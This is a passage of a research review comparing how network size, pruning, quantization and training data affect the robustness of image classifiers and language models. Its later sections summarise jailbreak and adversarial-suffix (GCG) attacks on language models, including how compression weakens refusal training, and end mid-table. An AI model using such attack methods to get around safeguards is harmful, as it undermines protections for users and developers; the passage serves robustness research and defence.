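With HARP, 90% pruning lowered robust accuracy by about four points but raised clean accuracy by two. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would see no damage even at 99% pruning. HYDRA lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but at 99% pruning the network kept 91% of its original clean accuracy and only 83% of its robust accuracy.

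PwoA and HARP started from the same network, so the difference between their results comes from what each method did to it. PwoA fine-tunes the student without generating adversarial examples. This preserved clean accuracy up to a pruning rate of 95%, but robust accuracy fell by eight points. Robust accuracy fell further when PwoA removed whole filters. At a pruning rate of 75%, the student was slightly more accurate than its teacher on clean images but 11.6 points less robust. Imitating a robust teacher is therefore not enough to keep its robustness, at least with this method. PwoA's student is a pruned copy of its teacher, so these results may not apply to a small network with its own architecture.

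Small networks can lose robustness at lower pruning rates than large ones. Sehwag and colleagues trained sparse versions of a 460,000-parameter network from scratch. The version missing 75% of the connections kept 92% of the full network's clean accuracy but only 74% of its robust accuracy. Larger networks declined more slowly. In one case, removing 90% of WRN-28-4's weights raised its robust accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, from 60.1% to 62.8%.

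How the remaining weights are distributed across layers also affects robustness, as it does in architecture design. Removing the smallest weights at the same rate in every layer of ResNet-18 left 30.0% robust accuracy at 99% pruning. A rule that sets a different rate for each layer raised this to 37.0% without extra training. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) proposes that pruning can also reduce robustness by leaving weight matrices that amplify some directions far more than others. Its method for limiting this imbalance beat an older pruning method by up to 8.7 points under AutoAttack.

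Later AutoAttack evaluations often gave lower robustness than pruning papers had reported, by about 2 to 6 points on CIFAR-10. But AutoAttack usually lowers the scores of unpruned networks too, so these gaps don't show that pruning makes PGD miss more weaknesses.

### Corrupted images

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how far they could prune a network before it lost more than half a point of accuracy. They used standard training and removed the smallest weights in several rounds, retraining after each. The corrupted images had noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes:

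| Network and data | Highest rate on clean images | Highest rate on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN-16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

These figures are averages, and for some kinds of noise almost any pruning of ResNet-20 lowered accuracy. Adding nine kinds of corruption to the training images restored much of the lost pruning range for other corruptions, but not for all of them.

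*A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson et al., 2021) found that some pruned networks classify corrupted images more accurately than the full network. It tested six pruning methods on five CIFAR-10 networks, removing 50% to 95% of the weights. Pruning once and then fine-tuning reduced accuracy on these images, as did pruning gradually during training. The other four methods generally matched or beat the full network. Two of them prune in rounds and restart the learning-rate schedule each time, and one of these also resets the remaining weights to their values from early in training. The other two leave the weights untrained and search a large, randomly initialized network for a good set of connections.

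The pruning method can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because Liebenwein and colleagues also restarted the learning-rate schedule after each round. The size of the starting network may matter, since Diffenderfer and colleagues found that heavy pruning of random networks worked better when the starting network was larger, and ResNet-20 is small. But VGG-16 isn't small, and it also lost much of its safe pruning range.

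Neither study tested adversarial attacks. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) did, and its 80% pruned networks beat unpruned ones at nearly every attack strength. However, the unpruned networks had standard training, while the pruned ones were trained with a different objective, so the gain may not come from pruning.

### Growing a network during training

*GRAPE* widens a narrow ResNet-18 during adversarial training, the reverse of pruning. The network starts with roughly 3 million of ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters. Each growth step multiplies the internal width of one block by $4^{1/10}$, or about 1.15, so ten steps bring a block to its normal width. The new channels' outgoing weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's outputs.

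The guided version widens the block whose output uses the most independent directions per internal channel. A block with 40 directions and 64 channels scores 0.63, so it would grow before one with 60 directions and 128 channels, which scores 0.47.

The best comparison uses the version that grows in a fixed order, because it ends as an ordinary ResNet-18. Its accuracy under PGD was about half a point higher than that of a ResNet-18 that had its full width throughout and used the same stabilized training. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 82.5% compared with 81.7%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and *GRAPE* didn't test the networks with AutoAttack.

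Even so, the results suggest that a network doesn't need its full width from the start of adversarial training. Unlike a pruned network, the grown one didn't start out as a larger network. But the finished network takes about as much computation to run as ResNet-18, so the experiment doesn't show that a much smaller one would be as robust. The comparison also doesn't match the computation spent on training.

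### How few weights are enough

A pruned network shows that its number of weights is enough for its level of robustness. On CIFAR-10, for example, about 306,000 weights are enough for 54.2% accuracy under PGD. This is an upper limit on the necessary size, since a better method might need fewer weights. The limit applies only to that level of robustness. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues implied a minimum of about five million parameters for roughly 71% robust accuracy at one compute budget, and none of these pruned networks comes close to that accuracy.

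A pruned network also doesn't show that a developer could have trained it without the large one. If training requires the large network, a company can still put a small robust network on a phone, but it must first pay to train the large one. This dependence can be severe, as in the MNIST failures, or mild, as in the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18.

Counting only the remaining weights leaves out the information in their positions. Recording which 1% of a network's weights remain takes about 8 bits per remaining weight, as much as storing an 8-bit weight. A 99% pruned VGG-16 with 8-bit weights therefore needs about 0.3 megabytes, compared with 61 for the full network at 32 bits. This extra information is one reason Bubeck and Sellke's bound for sparse networks includes a logarithm of the full size. Filter pruning avoids this issue by removing whole filters, so the MNIST networks of Ye and colleagues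 are the clearest evidence that a very small network can be robust. Filter pruning also makes networks run faster on ordinary hardware, whereas removing scattered weights speeds them up little.

### Quantization and language models

Quantization has reduced the robustness of image classifiers only slightly. Sehwag and colleagues stored the weights of their pruned networks in 8 bits, which cut storage by a factor of four and lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a point, even at 99% pruning. Raising the pruning rate of VGG-16 from 95% to 99%, a fivefold reduction in weights, lowered robust accuracy by seven points. Diffenderfer and colleagues used one bit per weight. Ensembles of their pruned networks took up as little as 1.67 megabytes and did about as well on corrupted images as a full network. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023)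 describes ATMC, a method that combines pruning, quantization and adversarial training. Its developers concluded that compression can preserve accuracy and robustness if the method takes robustness into account, while naive compression may reduce robustness.

Compressing a language model may weaken its training to refuse harmful requests. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, cites Chhabra and Khalili, who found that quantization usually changes a model's refusals less than pruning does. At 4 bits, the change is usually mild. This agrees with the image results, although a model can keep its usual refusals and still become easier to jailbreak.

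Quantization can also distort comparisons between language models of different sizes. Pal ran the models with fewer than 8 billion parameters in 4-bit form on a single GPU, but used hosted services for the larger ones. If 4-bit quantization made the small models easier to jailbreak, readers would wrongly attribute that effect to size. Testing the same model with and without 4-bit quantization would measure the effect, but Pal didn't run that test.

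## Comparisons of published image models of different sizes

Developers who need an image classifier often start from a published one. Researchers can test these networks without training any themselves. They download the weights, attack every network in the same way and plot robustness against parameter count. This takes little enough computation that they can compare dozens of networks, including some that few laboratories could afford to train at several sizes.

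Published networks differ in architecture, data and training as well as size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The smallest, ResNet-101, had a shorter training schedule, and ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with a different optimizer and stronger random changes to the training images. If ResNet-101 turns out less robust, any of these differences could be the reason.

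Published networks also aren't independent of one another, so a scatter plot of them can contain far fewer separate data points than it appears to. The same study considered the 24 highest-ranked robust ImageNet models on a leaderboard and had to exclude seven because they were ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L themselves, smaller versions of the two, or models built on their weights.

### Family and size in 18 ImageNet networks

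Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 networks from seven families, with 0.5 to 144 million parameters and standard training. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, excluded those each network already misclassified, and searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network choose a particular wrong class. The larger this perturbation, the more robust the network. The attacks nearly always succeeded, so failures can't have affected the averages much.

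They concluded that the family of a network matters more than its size. Their example is AlexNet, a simple design from 2012 with 60 million parameters, which was the most robust of all, and a MobileNet with 1.4 million, which was among the most vulnerable. That pair would fit the opposite conclusion just as well, since the larger network is the more robust one. Other networks in the study make the case better. The last column below comes from the line that Su and colleagues fitted to perturbation size, so these are approximate values and not separate measurements:

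| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 million | 56.9% | 9.6/255 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 71.5% | 6.5/255 |
| ResNet-152 | 61 million | 77.8% | 4.7/255 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56 million | 80.4% | 3.8/255 |
| NASNet | 89 million | 82.7% | 2.8/255 |

AlexNet and ResNet-152 are almost the same size, but AlexNet needs about twice the perturbation. NASNet is larger than both and needs the least.

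Su and colleagues interpret the line as a trade-off, in which halving a network's error rate reduces its robustness by about 0.02 (5/255). But they fitted the line only to networks on the frontier, which are those that no other network beats on both accuracy and robustness. Such a frontier must slope downward, because a network that beat another on both measures would exclude it from the frontier. The networks below the frontier don't fit a simple trade-off. For example, the MobileNet with 1.4 million parameters has a clean accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but none of AlexNet's robustness.

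Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were more accurate than shallower ones and slightly more robust to attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel. In a plot of all 18 networks, the more accurate ones can therefore appear less robust, even though accuracy and robustness rise together within these three families.

Models in the same family also have similar weaknesses. Adversarial examples made on one ResNet, DenseNet or VGG network fooled networks of other depths in the same family nearly every time, but were often much less effective against other families. Changing a network's depth apparently affected its weaknesses less than changing its design did.

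In one test, attack success rates alone would have been misleading. Su and colleagues required the wrong class's score to lead by 40, and the attack almost never succeeded on the 1.4-million-parameter MobileNet, even though tiny perturbations were enough to change its answer. Networks differ in the range of their scores, so a fixed lead is harder to reach on some than on others.

### The same four designs with and without adversarial training

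*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) removes one of the usual differences, because it used the same training procedure for four designs. They learned to classify 100 of the ImageNet classes. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, at the same perturbation limit of 0.25 throughout, and the ratio of the two:

| Network | Parameters | Standard training | Ratio | Adversarial training | Ratio |
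|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 25.0 million | 83.3% / 57.5% | 0.69 | 83.2% / 78.3% | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 79.0% / 45.9% | 0.58 | 79.3% / 73.6% | 0.93 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 68.9 million | 80.5% / 51.4% | 0.64 | 80.2% / 74.9% | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 82.5% / 41.4% | 0.50 | 80.0% / 74.6% | 0.93 |

With standard training, the smallest network is the most robust, 16 points ahead of the largest, which is the least robust. Their clean accuracies are nearly equal, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. Within the ResNet family, widening the network added 5.5 points. Su and colleagues likewise found that size helps modestly within a family and that differences between families are larger.

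Adversarial training removed most of the difference in the ratios. DenseNet-161 still had the highest robust accuracy, but mainly because it classified more clean images correctly. The limit of 0.25 is easy for these networks, which could make some differences hard to see, but at a limit of 3 the ratios after adversarial training still ranged only from 0.67 to 0.71. At that limit, the wide ResNet also fell behind ResNet-50, with 46.6% robust accuracy compared with 47.5%.

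### Effective dimensionality

If parameter count is a poor guide across families, another measure of a network's complexity might do better. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions in the space of weights the data have pinned down. (It has nothing to do with the effective dimension of the images themselves, which appears in the laws of robustness.) The measure starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives the curvature of the loss in one direction. For a chosen constant $z>0$,

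$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}.$$

A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above $z$ and hardly at all if it is far below. With $z=1$, a network with four parameters and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 effectively uses 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.01, or about 2.4, of its parameters.

Khachaturov and Mullins tested ResNet, ShuffleNet and YOLO classifiers of several sizes on ImageNet, and five families of networks, also in several sizes, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked the networks with PGD, AutoAttack and random noise, and measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Larger networks tended to be more robust than smaller ones in the same family, although the gain was sometimes marginal and some families showed none. They found little correlation between size and robustness across families.

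Effective dimensionality mostly fell as networks grew, and networks with lower effective dimensionality tended to be more robust. ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on CIFAR were the two exceptions to the first trend and the main exceptions to the second. If effective dimensionality measures a real property of networks, it would explain why adding parameters helps in some families and not in others, because the extra parameters would help only when they lead training to a simpler solution.

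The evidence for that explanation is still limited. Adversarial training also lowered effective dimensionality, by up to 31% when combined with extra data and a technique that perturbs the weights. Across these networks, relative accuracy was about 5.5 points higher for every 10-point drop in effective dimensionality. But adversarial training targets robustness directly, so the lower dimensionality may be a side effect. Khachaturov and Mullins also removed outliers, mainly poorly trained networks, before fitting a line to these results, and they don't claim the relationship is causal. The Hessian depends on the trained weights, so a developer can't use it to choose a network's size before training.

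### EfficientNets at a fixed image size

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger networks are more robust when they haven't been trained to resist attacks. They attacked ImageNet networks from five families using ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. In four of the families, whose largest networks had about 26 million parameters, accuracy under PGD rose with size. For example, ResNet-18 scored 2.4% and ResNet-50 scored 4.7%. Accuracy depended on family here too. DenseNet-121 scored 6.9% with less than a third of ResNet-50's parameters.

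The fifth family, EfficientNet, covers a wider range of sizes. Its designers used architecture search to find the smallest version, B0, and enlarged it step by step to B7. Accuracies in the table are top-5, which means that an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses:

| Version | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoPGD | Per-parameter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
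| B0 | 5.3 million | 91.36% | 8.11% | 25.61% | 14.90 |
| B1 | 7.8 million | 88.89% | 5.47% | 24.90% | 7.00 |
| B2 | 9.1 million | 92.77% | 11.40% | 25.77% | 11.79 |
| B3 | 12.2 million | 93.04% | 13.37% | 27.15% | 10.11 |
| B4 | 19.3 million | 92.73% | 16.99% | 29.64% | 7.86 |
| B5 | 30.4 million | 90.95% | 9.37% | 25.28% | 2.96 |
| B6 | 43.0 million | 91.86% | 11.71% | 26.17% | 2.55 |
| B7 | 66.4 million | 91.57% | 11.20% | 27.82% | 1.59 |

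Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that adding parameters improves robustness up to about 20 to 25 million, and that beyond this, adding parameters alone can't improve it. The table doesn't support such a general limit. Robustness doesn't rise steadily even among the small models, where B1 scores below B0. Above 20 million parameters, the evidence comes almost entirely from one family, and the test put that family's larger versions at a disadvantage.

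That disadvantage is image size. EfficientNet's designers enlarged the input image along with the network's width and depth, so each version has its own intended resolution. The test used images of 224 by 224 pixels for every version, which put the largest ones furthest from their intended resolution. B5, B6 and B7 also score below B4 on unmodified images, and Devaguptapu and colleagues suggest that this is probably why the designers vary the resolution. The decline in robustness could therefore come from the small images rather than from parameter count.

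Across the eight versions, accuracy under PGD also correlates more strongly with clean accuracy (rank correlation 0.86) than with parameter count (0.40). Eight networks are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but whatever lowered clean accuracy in B1 and B5 probably lowered accuracy under attack too.

On ImageNet, every network had higher accuracy under AutoPGD than under PGD, and B0's was three times as high. This is strange because AutoPGD is the improved version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, and Devaguptapu and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points, so it should lower accuracy more than PGD does. It did so for all but one network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they counted only the first guess. The top-5 scoring on ImageNet may be part of the reason, because an attack succeeds once the first guess is wrong, even if the right class is still in the top five. A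 fault in the set-up is also possible.

The choice of attack affects the apparent benefit of size. From B0 to B4, accuracy rises by 8.9 points under PGD but by only 4.0 under AutoPGD. ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-18 under PGD but less accurate under AutoPGD. The attacks may have been weak overall, since an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 24.3% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, whereas the reference network on RobustBench keeps 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same limit.

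The ranking of families also depended on the dataset, so no single ranking is likely to hold for every task. Under PGD, VGG-16 was the least robust network on ImageNet (1.6%) but the most robust on Flowers-102 (27.6%), a set of about 8,000 flower photographs.

### Why a score per parameter favours small networks

The last column of the EfficientNet table seems to show small networks winning easily. It begins with the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and PGD accuracy $A$, then multiplies by the size of the family's baseline network, $p_b$, divided by the size of the network in question, $p$:

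$$\text{score}=\frac{2CA}{C+A}\cdot\frac{p_b}{p}$$

B0 has a harmonic mean of 14.9 and a size ratio of 1. B4's harmonic mean is almost twice as high, at 28.7, but B4 is 3.7 times as large, so its score is only 7.9.

To keep the same score, a network with four times the parameters would need four times the harmonic mean, which soon becomes impossible because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A perfect network the size of B7, which classified every image correctly under every attack, would score 100 × 5.3/66.4, or about 8, still less than B0. The score measures how efficiently a family uses its parameters, as Devaguptapu and colleagues intended, so it isn't evidence that a small network is harder to fool. Their formula also allows a gentler penalty for size.

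### A log-linear fit across 36 networks

Zimmerli and colleagues covered a much wider range, from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They plotted the attack success rate (ASR) of 36 published networks against parameter count $p$ and fitted

$$\text{ASR}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}p,$$

with the result in percent. For 25 million parameters, $\log_{10}p$ is 7.40 and the predicted success rate is about 42%. For 1.1 billion, it is 9.04 and the prediction is about 20%. The line can't continue indefinitely, since it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

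The fit shows that the large networks in this collection are harder to disturb. It doesn't concern adversarial examples in the usual sense, however, because none of the attacks used gradients or searched for a weakness of the network under test. The success rate is an average over six categories of altered images:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
- two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the image
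- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds
- corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather
- drawings, sculptures and other artistic renditions of the objects

A network could do well on all of these and still fail completely under PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

The larger networks also tended to be trained on more data (the correlation between size and amount of data was 0.59). A ResNet-50 was trained on 1.2 million images, while one of the billion-parameter networks was trained on 22 billion. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the effects of size and data together, and attributed 12.5 points to each tenfold increase in size and only 0.5 to each tenfold increase in data. Such a fit cannot adjust for differences in image quality.

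Comparisons between networks of the same size suggest that data matter more than the two-variable fit predicts. Fine-tuning BEiTv2, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, on about 14 million images instead of 1.2 million lowered the success rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, ten times the improvement that the fit predicts for that much extra data. Four CLIP networks, which learn by matching images to captions, had 428 million parameters each but different training sets, and their success rates ranged from 18.5% to 27.1%. By the formula, an improvement that large through size alone would take 4.4 times as many parameters. Two of the four had trained on two billion images each, yet their rates differed by 5.5 points.

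The clearest evidence that larger networks are more robust comes from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. Its four versions range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters and are listed as trained on the same 142 million images. Attacks succeeded less often on the larger versions. The largest had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 networks, at 10.3%, about half of what the formula predicts from its size. Something besides parameter count must account for much of its robustness, and Zimmerli and colleagues point to the careful selection of its training images.

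Training on a particular disturbance can also make up for a large difference in size. In a simple ten-class task, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three epochs on images covered by one geometric pattern, then tested it on a denser, more opaque one. Its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 86.5% for a DINOv2 network more than three times as large, but the benefit carried over poorly to patterns in new colours.

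### Effective robustness on natural images

Many of these altered images test a network under distribution shift, meaning on data that differ from its training data. Some benchmarks corrupt images artificially, while others use unmodified photographs from a new source. ImageNetV2, for example, is a second test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Nearly every network scores lower on it than on the original test set.

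As under attack, a comparison has to separate robustness from clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new images, but the first lost much less. They propose a measure called effective robustness:

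$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of network $f$ on the standard test set, and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. If ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the new images, the first model has an effective robustness of 7 points.

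Taori and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by fitting a straight line to the accuracies of ordinary networks on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\ln(a/(1-a))$. Under this fit, the expected drop in accuracy shrinks as accuracy rises, which matters when comparing networks of different sizes. Suppose a shift lowers every network's logit by 0.5. A small network then falls from 70% to 59%, a drop of 11 points, and a large one from 90% to 85%, a drop of 5. Both have an effective robustness of zero, even though the large network appears twice as stable.

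The study tested 204 ImageNet networks, 78 of which had standard training on the usual data. These 78 ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNets, and their accuracy on ImageNetV2, plotted against their clean accuracy, fell almost exactly on one line, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. Once clean accuracy is known, parameter count and architecture can therefore explain almost nothing more about accuracy on ImageNetV2. The fit was looser on other shifts, where size could have some effect of its own. The $r^2$ was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, and 0.83 for one set of video frames.

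The ImageNet-A benchmark exaggerates the advantage of stronger networks because it includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on these photographs, while above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. If a small network is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 and a large one slightly more accurate, most of the difference between their ImageNet-A scores comes from how the images were chosen.

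### Pretraining data

The main exceptions to the line were networks trained on far more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above it, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 above. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below the line. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change.

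*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses this last result to rule out the number of images as the reason for CLIP's unusually high effective robustness. It attributes the robustness to the data, so the reason must be which images the training set contains. A large CLIP network that beats a small ImageNet network on new photographs may therefore owe its lead to its data, but plotting their results against parameter count would make the lead look like an effect of size.

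The choice of training data also affects how well networks recognize corrupted images. In tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, the four CLIP networks of equal size had success rates ranging from 29.6% to 51.6% on the most severe corruptions.

### Whether size helps at equal clean accuracy

Recent studies mostly agree with the 2020 result. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to add snow, fog, cartoon style and 11 other changes to pictures at gradually increasing strength. They tested more than 40 classifiers, including five sizes of ResNet and five of DeiT-3, a vision transformer. Larger networks tended to lose less accuracy. But when they adjusted for clean accuracy, the correlation between size and accuracy on the changed images was −0.358 for DeiT-3. They conclude that the improvement comes from better clean accuracy rather than from extra parameters.

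Their table of accuracies makes this less certain. All five DeiT-3 networks classify 91% or 92% of the generated images correctly before any change is applied. At the strongest setting, accuracy rises with every step in size, from 77% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. The small differences in clean accuracy on these images can't easily explain that gain. The adjustment probably used accuracy on real ImageNet photographs instead, which would mean the answer depends on the choice of clean test set.

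Whether larger ResNets are more robust depends on how one measures robustness. Of the five networks, ResNet-152 had the best score when Dünkel and colleagues subtracted each network's errors on unchanged images from its errors on changed ones, but the worst when they counted all errors on the changed images. ResNet-34 made the fewest errors overall. ResNet-152 did well on the first measure partly because its accuracy on unchanged images was slightly lower.

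In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) studied how sensitive 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families were to image scale. Clean accuracy explained 79% of the variation in sensitivity and was a better predictor than network size. The relationship with accuracy held when Kirupakaran left out any one family.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives stronger evidence on the effect of size, because it trained its own networks and tried several learning rates and weight decays at each size. Larger classifiers did no better on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, or on Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection on tissue from hospitals not in the training data. On FMoW, a collection of satellite images, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but larger networks did no better than ResNet-101.

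A larger network that is more accurate on all types of images still classifies more snowy or blurred images correctly. The adjusted results mean that a smaller network could match it on those images if better training or data raised its clean accuracy to the same level.

This rule doesn't extend to adversarial examples. VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 differed by 16 points under attack, although their clean accuracy was almost equal. Across the networks tested by Taori and colleagues, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to PGD and 0.24 with robustness to corruptions. Adversarially trained networks did have an advantage on consecutive video frames, scoring 6.7 points above the line on one dataset. But their clean accuracy was so much lower that the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still got fewer of the shifted frames right than an ordinary ResNet-50.

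## Controlled size experiments on language models

Language models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes than most published image classifiers do, because some developers have trained a single design at many sizes on the same text. The Pythia family, for example, has ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

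Howe and colleagues used Pythia for most of their experiments. To turn the models into classifiers, they replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This comparison is less controlled because Qwen2.5's developers haven't released the training data, and Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model trained on about 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion.

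### Why classification gives a clear test

It is hard to say exactly when an attack on a chatbot has succeeded, since a reply can be partly harmful, or willing but useless. In a task with two labels, the attack succeeds if a correct answer becomes wrong. Even very small models can learn such tasks, so the same test works across the whole range of sizes. Howe and colleagues trained each Pythia model on 20,000 examples of each of six tasks. The table gives the lowest accuracies they report on unattacked text:

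| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
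| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Leaving out the examples that a model got wrong before the attack doesn't fully separate robustness from ability on the harder tasks. Random guessing on Helpful would score about 50%. A model that could reliably classify 22% of the examples and answered the rest at random would score 61%, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky. An attack can probably reverse a lucky answer more easily than one based on real ability. Spam and PasswordMatch largely avoid this problem because models of every size get nearly all the examples right.

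A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o judges whether each reply answers the request, and the attack's success rate counts only requests that Qwen2.5 refused before the attack.

### Size without adversarial training

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text and uses the model's gradients to repeatedly replace them with more damaging ones. Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack successfully, but the benefit depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

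Clean accuracy doesn't explain this pattern. The largest model was eight or nine points more accurate than the smallest on both IMDB and WordLength, yet robustness improved only on IMDB. Chance may explain some of the irregularities, because Howe and colleagues used only one pretrained model of each size, although they fine-tuned each at least three times.

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and Helpful showed no obvious trend. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the largest Qwen2.5 model tested has only 28 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's training data also contributed, since larger models had generated much of it. Overall, extra size was no more reliable as a defence here than it was for image classifiers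 with standard training.

On StrongREJECT, by contrast, every increase in size made Qwen2.5 more robust. The attack success rate covers only requests the model refused before the attack, but this selection probably didn't create the trend. The smallest model refused only 55.6% of requests, so it was attacked on just those it was most inclined to refuse. The largest refused 98.1%, which must include more borderline requests, and it still resisted better. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare chat models with and without safety training.

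### What it costs to attack a larger model

A larger model can take more compute to attack without being any easier to defend. Each GCG step runs the model, so the same number of steps takes about 1,500 times as much compute against the largest Pythia classifier as against the smallest. Howe and colleagues remove this effect by dividing the attack's compute by the model's pretraining compute. All Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so a given number of attack steps uses the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size.

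With $\kappa$ as this fraction and $\rho$ as the attack success rate, their results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b.$$

While the success rate $\rho$ is small, it grows in proportion to $\kappa^a$, so ten times the compute roughly triples it if $a$ is 0.5 and doubles it if $a$ is 0.3. On four of the six tasks, $a$ tended to fall as Pythia models grew, so extra GCG steps helped an attacker less against large models. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, $a$ hardly depended on size. With BEAST, an attack that builds its tokens without gradients, $a$ instead rose with size on Spam.

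*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and reached a similar conclusion. Attacks on the larger models took more compute, but resistance to jailbreaks didn't necessarily improve to the same degree. If developers measure security by the compute an attack requires, a larger model looks more secure partly because it takes more compute to run, which won't stop an attacker who has enough.

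### Adversarial training: fewer examples, more compute

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG in rounds. In each round, they attacked some of the training examples, added 200 of the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. With further rounds it fell below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on clean data usually held steady or improved.

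Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but less compute-efficient, because each round took more compute. Howe and colleagues ran 60 rounds on the smallest Pythia model and five on the largest. Compute per round is roughly proportional to parameter count, so the smallest model's 60 rounds took less than 1% of the compute of the largest model's five. The size a developer would prefer therefore depends on whether attacked examples or compute is scarcer. The scaling laws for image classifiers involve the same choice between a larger network and more training.

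The attack schedule may exaggerate the large models' sample efficiency. Howe and colleagues increased GCG from 8 to 64 steps over training, however many rounds a model had. By its fifth round, the largest model was training on 64-step attacks, while the smallest was training on attacks of about 13 steps. Stronger training examples could account for some of the large models' faster progress. Comparing models trained with the same attack strength in each round would show how much.

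Adversarial training didn't widen the large models' lead. Where they started out more robust, they stayed ahead, but models of all sizes improved at similar rates. Size made more difference when the test attack differed from the training attack:

| Trained against | Tested against | Effect of size in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
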